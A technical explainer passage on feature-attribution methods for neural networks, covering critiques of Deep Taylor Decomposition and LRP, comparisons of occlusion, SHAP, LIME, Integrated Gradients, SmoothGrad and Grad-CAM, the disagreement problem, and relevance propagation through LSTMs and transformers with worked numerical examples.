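Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether the theory meets its own conditions. For a ReLU network, the first-order formula is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same linear region. They proved that working layer by layer, which was hoped to make root points easier to find, cannot enlarge the permitted region, because the layers above still limit it. DTD's rules are based only on where a single neuron reaches zero and don't take the rest of the network into account.

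Sixt and Landgraf built a random network with three layers of ten neurons and compared the gradient at 1,000 inputs with the gradient at the corresponding root points. The two gradients should always agree, but none of the four rules tested met this requirement. For LRP-gamma with γ = 1, the gradients agreed for only 38.7 per cent of the root points. For the same rule, 13.85 per cent of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two points cannot account for the score. A tiny, untrained network is enough for a counterexample, and Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions, but the experiment doesn't measure how much these mismatches degrade a heatmap.

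The condition on biases has a similar flaw. Montavon and colleagues ruled out positive biases so that the all-zero input would always be a root point. But for max(0, x − 1) at x = 3, where the score is 2, the function and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so the formula assigns no relevance.

The constant c_k in the relevance model has the same problem. Sixt and Landgraf argue that it can be constant at most within a linear region, because a different input can change the output completely. For LRP-0, c_k is constant within each region because it equals the gradient. For LRP-gamma and the alpha-beta rule, it contains ratios that vary with the activations, so in a deep network it changes even within one region. The assumption that c_k is constant is therefore least accurate for the rules that improve on the gradient. Samek and colleagues present the relevance model as an approximation,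 which they use because the true function is too complex to analyse.

Sixt and Landgraf's most general objection concerns the freedom to choose root points. They proved that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the full recursive procedure again reduces to a gradient times a difference from a reference point. If the root points move with the input, almost any result is possible. For a neuron with activation a = 2 and relevance a − ã, one user might fix the root point ã at 1, while another might set ã = 1 + 5·(a − 2). Both get a relevance of 1. But the next expansion needs the derivative of this relevance, which is 1 for the first user and −4 for the second, so they pass down different amounts.

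LRP's published rules don't exploit this loophole, since the relevance model treats c_k as a constant and never differentiates the root point. The objection is that the theory would justify other rules just as well. It also gives no basis for choosing between the published ones. The developers' 2019 overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, presents DTD as a theoretical justification of the method. But Sixt and Landgraf quote its advice on choosing rules, which is to inspect the network's layers and ask the user which kind of explanation is most understandable. Choosing rules by understandability could favour an unfaithful heatmap.

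### Why some rules ignore the later layers

Another objection, which applies however the rules are derived, is that they can produce nearly the same heatmap for every class. For a given input, each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix whose entries are the shares that neurons pass down. With the alpha-beta rule at α = 1, none of these shares is negative. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The heatmaps for different classes then differ only in scale, and rescaling the colours removes that difference.

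A small example shows how the relevance for two classes can become nearly identical in lower layers. Suppose that in every layer, the first of two neurons passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second neuron passes 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and another with all of it on the second, (0, 1). One layer down, they have (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they have about (0.58, 0.42) and (0.56, 0.44), and after five the shares differ by less than 0.003. The differences shrink because each step takes averages.

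Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each neuron passes twice its relevance to one neuron and minus one times its relevance to the other, the relevance values for the two classes become (2, −1) and (−1, 2), then (5, −4) and (−4, 5). They stay distinct but keep growing, which is how LRP-0 becomes noisy. Sixt and colleagues observed the same trade-off, finding that sufficiently large values of α stop the convergence but give noisy heatmaps.

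Sixt and colleagues tested for convergence by replacing the relevances near the output with random vectors and checking whether the results pointed in the same direction closer to the input. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. With α = 1, even a six-layer network exceeded 0.999999. LRP-0 did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that passes down differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. DeepLIFT did converge when they removed this interaction, which is good evidence that the lack of interaction causes convergence.

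The theorem covers the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, and the experiments also cover α = 2. The theorem also applies to the rule for bounded inputs, although composites use that rule only at the pixels. LRP-epsilon falls outside the theorem because it keeps the signs of LRP-0. Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-gamma. It has negative shares but approaches the alpha-beta rule as γ grows, so the risk should depend on γ.

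### The developers' replies

LRP's developers had already noticed that relevance can lose its connection to the class. Sixt and Landgraf cite the developers' earlier advice to use few fully connected layers to avoid this. The advice fits the theorem, because fully connected layers mix all their inputs and converge fastest.

The main practical answer is the composite, which separated the cat from the dog in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' example. Sixt and colleagues accept that it helps on VGG-16 but found that the upper layers control only the coarse distribution of relevance over the image and hardly affect the fine pattern within each region. On ResNet-50 the composite did not solve the problem, because the later convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions and mix information across most of it. Sixt and colleagues did not test the composites with LRP-gamma that Samek and colleagues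 prefer.

Samek and colleagues also recommend explaining the log-odds. Doing so changes the relevances at the top of the network, so it can help only if the layers below preserve the difference. If the propagation has fully converged, the change could only rescale the heatmap or flip its sign.

Another reply came in 2022, when members of the group tested LRP on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 highlighted the right objects, and they suggested that the convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, with 93.47 per cent accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question moved the highlights to other objects, but asking LRP to explain a wrong answer produced no visible change. They attribute this to the network's design. The question enters at the middle layers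 and alters the activations that LRP uses. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object while containing almost no information about why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere".

### A derivation for one neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) derives the propagation rules for a single neuron and for the one-layer network in the 2015 proofs, where the constant is known exactly, but it is only a heuristic for deep networks. It is still useful because it ties each rule to a reference point that users can examine, and it explains why pixels need a different rule from hidden neurons. It does not guarantee that the heatmap is faithful, however, and the case for composites rests on experiments. Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair DTD and suggest methods with a simpler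 rationale, such as testing which information one can delete without changing the output.

More recent theory has tried to reinterpret these heatmaps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that methods with modified backward rules show which input information the network used in its decision, rather than scoring the inputs. This would explain why a heatmap can outline an object convincingly yet barely change with the chosen class. But relevance could then no longer be read as a share of the output score, which was the purpose of conservation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, and lists modified backward rules among them, with Guided Backprop as the example. In LRP, the corresponding choices are the rule for each layer, its parameters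 and the output being explained.

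## How do other explanation methods work, and why do they disagree?

LRP needs a propagation rule for every layer. The other main attribution methods do without such rules and use only the network's outputs or its ordinary gradients. They need choices of their own, above all a baseline, the reference input that stands for absent features, and they often give different results for the same prediction. The two-input network from the earlier sections is small enough to show why:

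f = max(0, x1 + x2) + 2·max(0, x1 − x2)

At (2, 1) the score is 5. The baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and measures how far the score drops:

R_i = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion for images, in which a grey square covers one part of the picture after another. The aim was to test whether a classifier recognises the object itself or relies on its surroundings. The square also adds edges that were not in the photograph, so Samek and colleagues mention filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model instead.

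In the small network, setting x1 to zero lowers the score from 5 to 1, so x1 gets 4. Setting x2 to zero raises the score to 6, so x2 gets −1. These relevances add up to 3 rather than the score of 5, so occlusion does not satisfy conservation.

The function max(x1, x2) at (1, 1) shows a worse problem. Either input alone is enough for the score of 1, so removing one changes nothing and both get zero. The same can happen with a photograph of two dogs if covering either dog leaves the "dog" score high.

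### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this by testing each feature in combination with every possible set of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. For a network, we start at the baseline and add the features one by one. Each feature gets the change in the score at the moment it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

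R_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(x_S∪{i}) − f(x_S)]

Here S runs over all sets of features that exclude i, and x_S is the input with only the features in S present. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The small network's two inputs can be added in two orders. If x1 comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 6, and x2 then lowers it to 5. If x2 comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and x1 then adds 4. On average x1 gets 5 and x2 gets 0, because the two effects of x2 cancel even though the network uses it. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), whichever input comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half.

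Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's score among its features so that the shares add up to the score, interchangeable features get equal shares, features with no effect get nothing, and the shares for two models added together are the sums of the shares for each. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used a closely related result to argue for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework for computing Shapley values for machine-learning models. They showed that, within a broad class of methods that includes LRP, every method other than Shapley values either produces relevances that don't add up to the score or can lower a feature's relevance when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's contribution.

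The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define f(x_S) as the average prediction over all inputs that share the known features, but this is hard to compute, so they approximate it by treating the features as independent. Suppose a model returns x1, and x2 is always an exact copy of x1, with an average of zero. At (1, 1), the original definition gives each feature an attribution of one half, because it credits x2 for revealing x1. The approximation gives x1 the full attribution of 1, because it credits only the features the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent.

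Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's judgements. They asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The men had earned $1 for each correct answer by the best player. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods tested. This is evidence of plausibility, because the participants were dividing credit for a rule they already understood.

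The main drawback of SHAP is the amount of computation it needs. An exact calculation requires a score for every subset of features, which means 128 scores for seven features and about a million for twenty. For an image, adding the pixels in even a single order takes many runs of the network, because each added pixel requires another run. Practical versions of SHAP therefore use a sample of the subsets or treat larger regions of the image as single features.

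### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction with a simpler model that imitates the original one near the input in question. Their method, LIME, creates many altered versions of the input, records the scores, and fits a model such as a linear one. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and replaces some of them with an average colour. For text, it deletes words. The linear version minimises

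Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − R_0 − Σ_i R_i · z_i]²

where z_i is 1 if the altered version keeps feature i and 0 if it does not, R_0 is a constant, and the weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. LIME can also add a penalty that limits how many features the explanation uses.

The weights can change the result considerably. The small network's input has four versions, which score 5 (both features kept), 6 (only x1), 1 (only x2) and 0 (neither). No linear model fits all four scores exactly. If the versions have equal weights, the best fit gives x1 a relevance of 5 and x2 a relevance of 0, the same as the Shapley values. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that the version with neither feature has no weight, the model fits the other three exactly and gives x1 a relevance of 4 and x2 a relevance of −1, the same as occlusion.

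Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which this regression always produces Shapley values:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)]

Here |z| is the number of features kept and C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten features, a version that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five. The weights are infinite for the full input and the empty one, so the linear model must match both scores exactly. This method, called Kernel SHAP, needed fewer runs of the model in their tests than sampling random orders did.

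LIME and Kernel SHAP normally use a random sample of altered inputs, so repeated runs can differ. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared each method's feature rankings with fewer samples to its ranking with 1,024. In one of two settings, the rank correlation rose from 0.67 with 128 samples to 0.84 with 512 for Kernel SHAP, and from 0.62 to 0.79 for LIME. The test covered only ten inputs, but it suggests that several hundred samples may be too few for a stable ranking.

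### Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

A single gradient describes the network at one point only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the score rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x would get no relevance. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x̃ to the input:

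R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̃ + t·(x − x̃)) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. The relevances always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

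In the small network, both hidden neurons are active along the whole line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the gradient is constant at (3, −1). Integrated Gradients then gives (6, −1), the same as LRP-0. The same happens in every ReLU network without biases, so averaging along a line from the zero input does not reduce the problem of shattered gradients. In their experiments, Samek and colleagues therefore averaged over several lines that start at random points near zero.

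Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, and with up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check that the relevances add up to approximately the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline, and to choose a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. But with a black baseline, black pixels get no relevance, as under LRP-0, even if the network recognises an object by its dark colour.

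They also argue that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical attributions, and they criticise LRP for violating this condition. Their example consists of the following two networks:

max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2)) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

At (3, 1) both networks return 1, and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP-gamma with γ = 1 gives (1.5, −0.25) for the first and about (1.6, −0.33) for the second. This difference is a defect if the aim is to explain the function from inputs to outputs, but less clearly so if the aim is to explain how a particular network computes its score.

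*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages gradients around the input instead of along a line. It adds random noise ε to n copies of the input and takes the mean:

R = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + ε)

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), SmoothGrad gave the sharpest heatmaps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. In the small network, the gradient is (3, −1) at the input but (1, 1) on the other side of the line x1 = x2. If a tenth of the noisy copies cross that line, SmoothGrad averages the gradients to (2.8, −0.8). These numbers measure sensitivity to small changes and do not add up to the score. The same smoothing also works with other gradient methods, such as Integrated Gradients.

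### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, looks at a late layer instead of the pixels. Each convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, and each map shows where in the image the network detected a certain pattern. *Grad-CAM* (2016) combines the maps A_k of the last convolutional layer:

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k)

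The weight α_k is the gradient of the class score with respect to map k, averaged over all positions. Suppose two maps have activations of 4 and 3 at some position, and weights of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 3 = −1, which the heatmap shows as zero. Evidence against the class is therefore missing from the heatmap, and the heatmap's values do not add up to the score.

Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs one forward pass and a backward pass through only the top of the network. But its heatmaps are coarse. In ResNet-50, each of the 7 × 7 positions in the last grid covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. *Grad-CAM* therefore also combines its maps with finer gradient heatmaps.

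### Where the differences come from

For a model with two features, we can split the score into the effect of x1 alone, the effect of x2 alone, and an interaction, which is the remainder when both are present. In the small network, x1 alone raises the score to 6 and x2 alone raises it to 1. Together they raise it only to 5, so the interaction is −2. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classifies methods partly by how much of these interactions they include. Occlusion adds the whole interaction to each feature, and Shapley values add half of it to each. Integrated Gradients depends on what the network does along the line from the baseline to the input, and never uses the score for x1 or x2 alone.

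| Function and input | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Occlusion | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network at (2, 1) | 6 | 1 | −2 | (4, −1) | (5, 0) | (6, −1) |
| max(x1, x2) at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | depends on how software handles ties |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 3·x1 − x2 at (2, 1) | 6 | −1 | 0 | (6, −1) | (6, −1) | (6, −1) |

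Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, x1 and x2. Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to the input, so raising x2 alone would not change the score. Shapley values split the credit because the score stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

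The last row shows how the methods agree on linear models. If f(x) = Σ_i w_i·x_i, removing feature i changes the score by w_i·x_i, whatever the other features are, and the gradient is w_i everywhere. Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore all give w_i·x_i. So do LRP-0, LIME without a penalty, and SmoothGrad multiplied by the input.

The small network equals 3·x1 − x2 as long as x1 is larger than x2 and their sum is positive. Setting x2 to zero keeps the input within this region, so occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give x2 a relevance of −1. Setting x1 to zero moves it outside, to (0, 1), where the second hidden neuron switches off and the network returns 1 instead of the −1 that the linear formula would give. Occlusion therefore gives x1 a relevance of 4 instead of 6.

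These three methods agree when a model is curved but its features don't interact. In a model such as g(x1) + h(x2), each feature has the same effect whatever the other's value, and all three methods recover that effect. Gradient times input can still be wrong, as it is for the function that flattens at x = 1.

Even on linear models, the methods agree only if they share a baseline. With independent features, SHAP gives each feature w_i times the difference between its value and its average. If both inputs in the last row average 1, the result is (3, 0) instead of (6, −1). Correlated features also cause disagreement, as in the example of the exact copy. *GRANITE* (2026) demonstrates this for a feature that enters a model linearly and has no interactions.

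### Speed and access

Samek and colleagues measured how many explanations per second three of the methods produced on a graphics processor:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |

The speeds date from 2021, but their ratios mostly reflect how often each method has to run the network. For occlusion, Samek and colleagues moved a patch of 32 × 32 pixels across the image in steps of 16, which takes 169 runs if the patch stays inside the image. They used 25 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients, near the lower end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, while LRP needed a single forward and backward pass. At the VGG-16 speeds, explaining a million images would take less than an hour and a half with LRP, two days with Integrated Gradients and almost five days with occlusion.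 Occlusion would be much slower for finer heatmaps, since moving the patch one pixel at a time would take 37,249 runs, or about a minute and a half per image.

The slower methods often need less access to the model. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only its outputs, so they work even on a commercial model that users can only query over the internet. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad need gradients, so they work on almost any neural network but not on a decision tree. Grad-CAM also needs the activations of a convolutional layer. LRP needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each, which makes it the hardest of these methods to apply to a new type of network.

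### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists said methods disagreed when they gave different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave features opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

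Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. If one method's top three features are age, prior offences and sex, in that order, and another method swaps the first two, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is one third.

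They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated on some predictions. The methods disagreed more on text. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of the picture and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

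Random sampling explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilised, and calculated Shapley values for COMPAS exactly. Much of the disagreement follows from the formulas. On COMPAS, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity to a small change in a feature, while the other two multiply by the feature's value to estimate its contribution, so a low correlation between the two pairs does not show that either is unfaithful.

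Practitioners rarely resolved disagreements this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent of the pairs that included that method. They mostly cited a method's theory or publication date, or said that an explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86 per cent had no principled approach, which is 12 of these 14 people.

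Later work has found similar disagreement. In a credit-risk model examined in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. The paper advises against averaging the two rankings, since the result depends on how the numbers are rescaled and doesn't reflect a real consensus. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, stresses that changing the baseline or other settings can cause disagreement within a single method, and that methods which agree can all be wrong.

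Some of the variation comes from the models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets and found that models of different types, such as trees and linear models, often had substantially different attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, retraining the same type of model with a different random seed could change which feature ranked first. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second. Faithful rankings for the two models will then differ, and a ranking can stay the same across both only if it treats the features as tied.

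*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) is a partial counterpoint because it proves that the usual axioms lead to similar attributions. But similar attributions can differ in ways that matter to a user. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, yet in the small network one gives x2 a relevance of 0 and the other gives it −1.

There is also no consensus on what to do about disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them. This changes the model and does not establish that the shared explanation is faithful. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as useful information about the model and provides a visual tool for investigating it. Disagreement can reduce users' trust. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), 15 experts in learning science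 trusted models less as the models' explanations diverged, although they accepted the same differences between human teaching assistants.

### Choosing a method

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually the wrong question, because each depends on different assumptions. This is convincing for the small network, where all the results are exact. In practice, a user should first give both methods the same output, features and baseline, and enough samples. Any remaining difference may then come from what the methods measure:

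| What the user wants to know | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How far would the score fall if this one feature were missing? | Occlusion |
| What does the feature add on average, across all combinations of the others? | Shapley values |
| Which simple model behaves like this one for similar inputs? | LIME |
| How did each feature contribute as the input moved away from the baseline? | Integrated Gradients |
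| Which features is the score most sensitive to in the neighbourhood of this input? | SmoothGrad |
| Roughly where in the image is the evidence for this class? | Grad-CAM |
| How does the score divide among the neurons of each layer and the inputs? | LRP |

None of these methods reliably predicts how the output will change when a feature is set to a new value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proved that for moderately complex models, complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing at this task without strong extra assumptions. In the small network, x2 has a Shapley value of 0, but raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowers the score from 5 to 4.5. To find out whether a higher income would change a loan decision, someone has to run the model again with the higher income.

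## How is relevance propagated through a transformer?

Large language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, which multiply activations by other activations. The propagation rules for ordinary layers don't cover such products, because they divide relevance among activations and treat the weights as fixed. Suppose a network computes 0.5 × 4 = 2, and both factors depend on the input. Gradient times input gives the first factor 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the second 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the relevances add up to 4, twice the output. An even split gives each factor 1. A third option is to treat the 0.5 as a fixed weight, so the 4 gets all the relevance. Versions of LRP for transformers differ mainly in which of these options they use and where in the network they use them.

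### Where the products come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Image transformers do the same with patches of a picture. A series of blocks then updates these lists. In a language model, the last token's final list determines the score of every possible next token.

Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. It computes three further lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. The product of token j's query and token i's key gives a score for how well they match. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights p_ij that add up to 1, and the output for token j is the weighted sum of the values:

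y_j = Σ_i p_ij · v_i

An attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and a layer usually has several heads. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. In many current models it is gated, meaning it computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them number by number, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a stable range by dividing them by a measure of their size, such as their standard deviation.

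### Gates in recurrent networks

LRP's developers had already met this problem in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. An LSTM multiplies each signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four ways of dividing the relevance of this product between gate and signal. One gives everything to the signal, one splits it evenly, and two divide it in proportion to the total inputs of the gate and the signal, one keeping their signs and the other ignoring them. The argument for the first is that a gate controls the flow of information but carries none itself.

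They tested the rules on an LSTM that rates the sentiment of film reviews, by deleting up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences in order of relevance. Giving all the relevance to the signal worked about as well as occlusion when they deleted the most relevant words, while the other three rules were hardly better than deleting words at random. They also trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two numbers in a longer sequence, so that the correct attribution was known. When the signal took all the relevance, the relevance of each number correlated with its value at above 0.999. When the relevance was split evenly, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.51, and only 54 per cent of the relevance fell on the two numbers.

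But the winning rule, which gives all the relevance to the signal, failed in another experiment. In a simple game, coins counted only after the player had picked up a moneybag. The LSTM that predicted the final reward stored the moneybag in its memory and used that memory to open the gate of its coin counter. The winning rule therefore gave the moneybag no relevance, while the even split gave it some. The right rule depends on what a trained network sends through its gates. Arras and colleagues also found that the winning rule did worse on arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because the larger networks used gates to store the numbers.

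### Treating attention as fixed

Early work on transformers adapted the existing rules. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, for example, used LRP in 2019 to measure the relevance of attention heads in a translation model, and stopped there without continuing to the input tokens. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, then worked out where gradient times input loses conservation. Attention heads are one place, because the attention weights depend on the same tokens that they multiply. Normalisation is worse. If a layer divides activations by their standard deviation, doubling them all leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradient registers almost no effect. The relevance that survives is the fraction

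ε / (ε + Var[x])

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about a millionth is left.

Their solution is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. Both layers then become linear, and LRP-0 applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i · p_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ · p_i′j) · R(y_j)

A programmer only has to set the software to ignore the gradients of these terms and then compute gradient times input as usual, which takes no longer than before.

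Ali and colleagues tested these rules on nine datasets by starting with an empty input and adding tokens (or parts of a graph) in order of relevance. The faster the probability of the correct class rose, the higher the score. On short film-review sentences, gradient times input scored 0.847, the attention rule alone 0.855, the normalisation rule alone 0.907 and the two together 0.908. On longer reviews, the attention rule alone lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the improvement on this test thus came from the normalisation rule.

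They also explained the difference between the positive and negative scores of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to rate film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But "lee" and "barry" were among the names that pushed the rating up most, and "chan" and "castro" were among those that pushed it down.

The drawback of holding the attention weights fixed is that queries and keys receive no relevance. For example, if someone asks how high an expedition climbed in 1922, the year may help the model find the right sentence in a long article without supplying any part of the answer. This rule misses that contribution because it goes through the queries and keys.

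### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate relevance through the attention weights as well. The group, which includes several of LRP's developers, uses a separate rule for each operation:

- **Matrix products.** For an output O_jp = Σ_i A_ji · V_ip, each term first gets relevance in proportion to its size and then splits it evenly between its two factors. The attention weight A_ji gets Σ_p A_ji · V_ip · R_jp / (2·O_jp + ε), and the value V_ip gets the same expression summed over j. The product of queries and keys works in the same way.
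- **Softmax.** If x_i is a score, s_i the resulting weight and R_i the relevance that arrives at that weight, the score gets x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j).
- **Normalisation.** Each number keeps its relevance through the division, in effect the same rule as that of Ali and colleagues.
- **Gating.** When N numbers are multiplied, each gets 1/N of the relevance, so the two sides of a gated layer get half each. A nonlinear function with one input and one output passes on everything.

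Linear layers use LRP-epsilon, except in image transformers, where LRP-gamma reduces noise.

The following attention head shows how the methods differ. Its two scores are 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The two values are 4 and 0, so the output is 3. The second token's value and score get no relevance because both are zero.

| Method | First value | First score | Sum |
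|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.82 | 3.82 |
| Attention weights fixed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance at the softmax, which absorbs the missing 1.09. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over N scores returns 1/N for each even when all the scores are zero, so the scores do not account for the whole output. They attribute the rest to a hidden bias. Earlier methods redistributed this share to the scores, which could give relevance to a score of exactly zero. The next step toward the input then divides by that zero. In an example with the language model LLaMA 2, the relevances exploded and the heatmap resembled random noise. Biases in the linear layers also absorb relevance, as in other networks.

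A weakness of the softmax rule is that it can assign relevance differently even when the attention weights and output are the same. In the same head, subtracting 1.10 from both scores leaves the weights and output unchanged. But the scores are now 0 and −1.10, and the rule moves the relevance of 0.41 from the first score to the second. The relevance assigned to the factors of a product similarly depends on how they are grouped. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, an even split gives 8 to each factor if the network computes a single product of all three. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12, and if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP's explanation therefore depends on how a calculation is carried out, which Sundararajan and colleagues had criticised in older versions of LRP.

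The even split also did badly on the LSTMs for film reviews. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Removing either factor makes the product zero, so the two factors are interchangeable and receive equal credit. The even split is a reasonable default when both factors may carry information, but the derivation does not show that both do in a given network.

To test faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches from least to most relevant, then from most to least, and measured the gap between the model's score curves for the two orders. A larger gap indicates a more faithful explanation. For questions about a text, they measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the annotated answer, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

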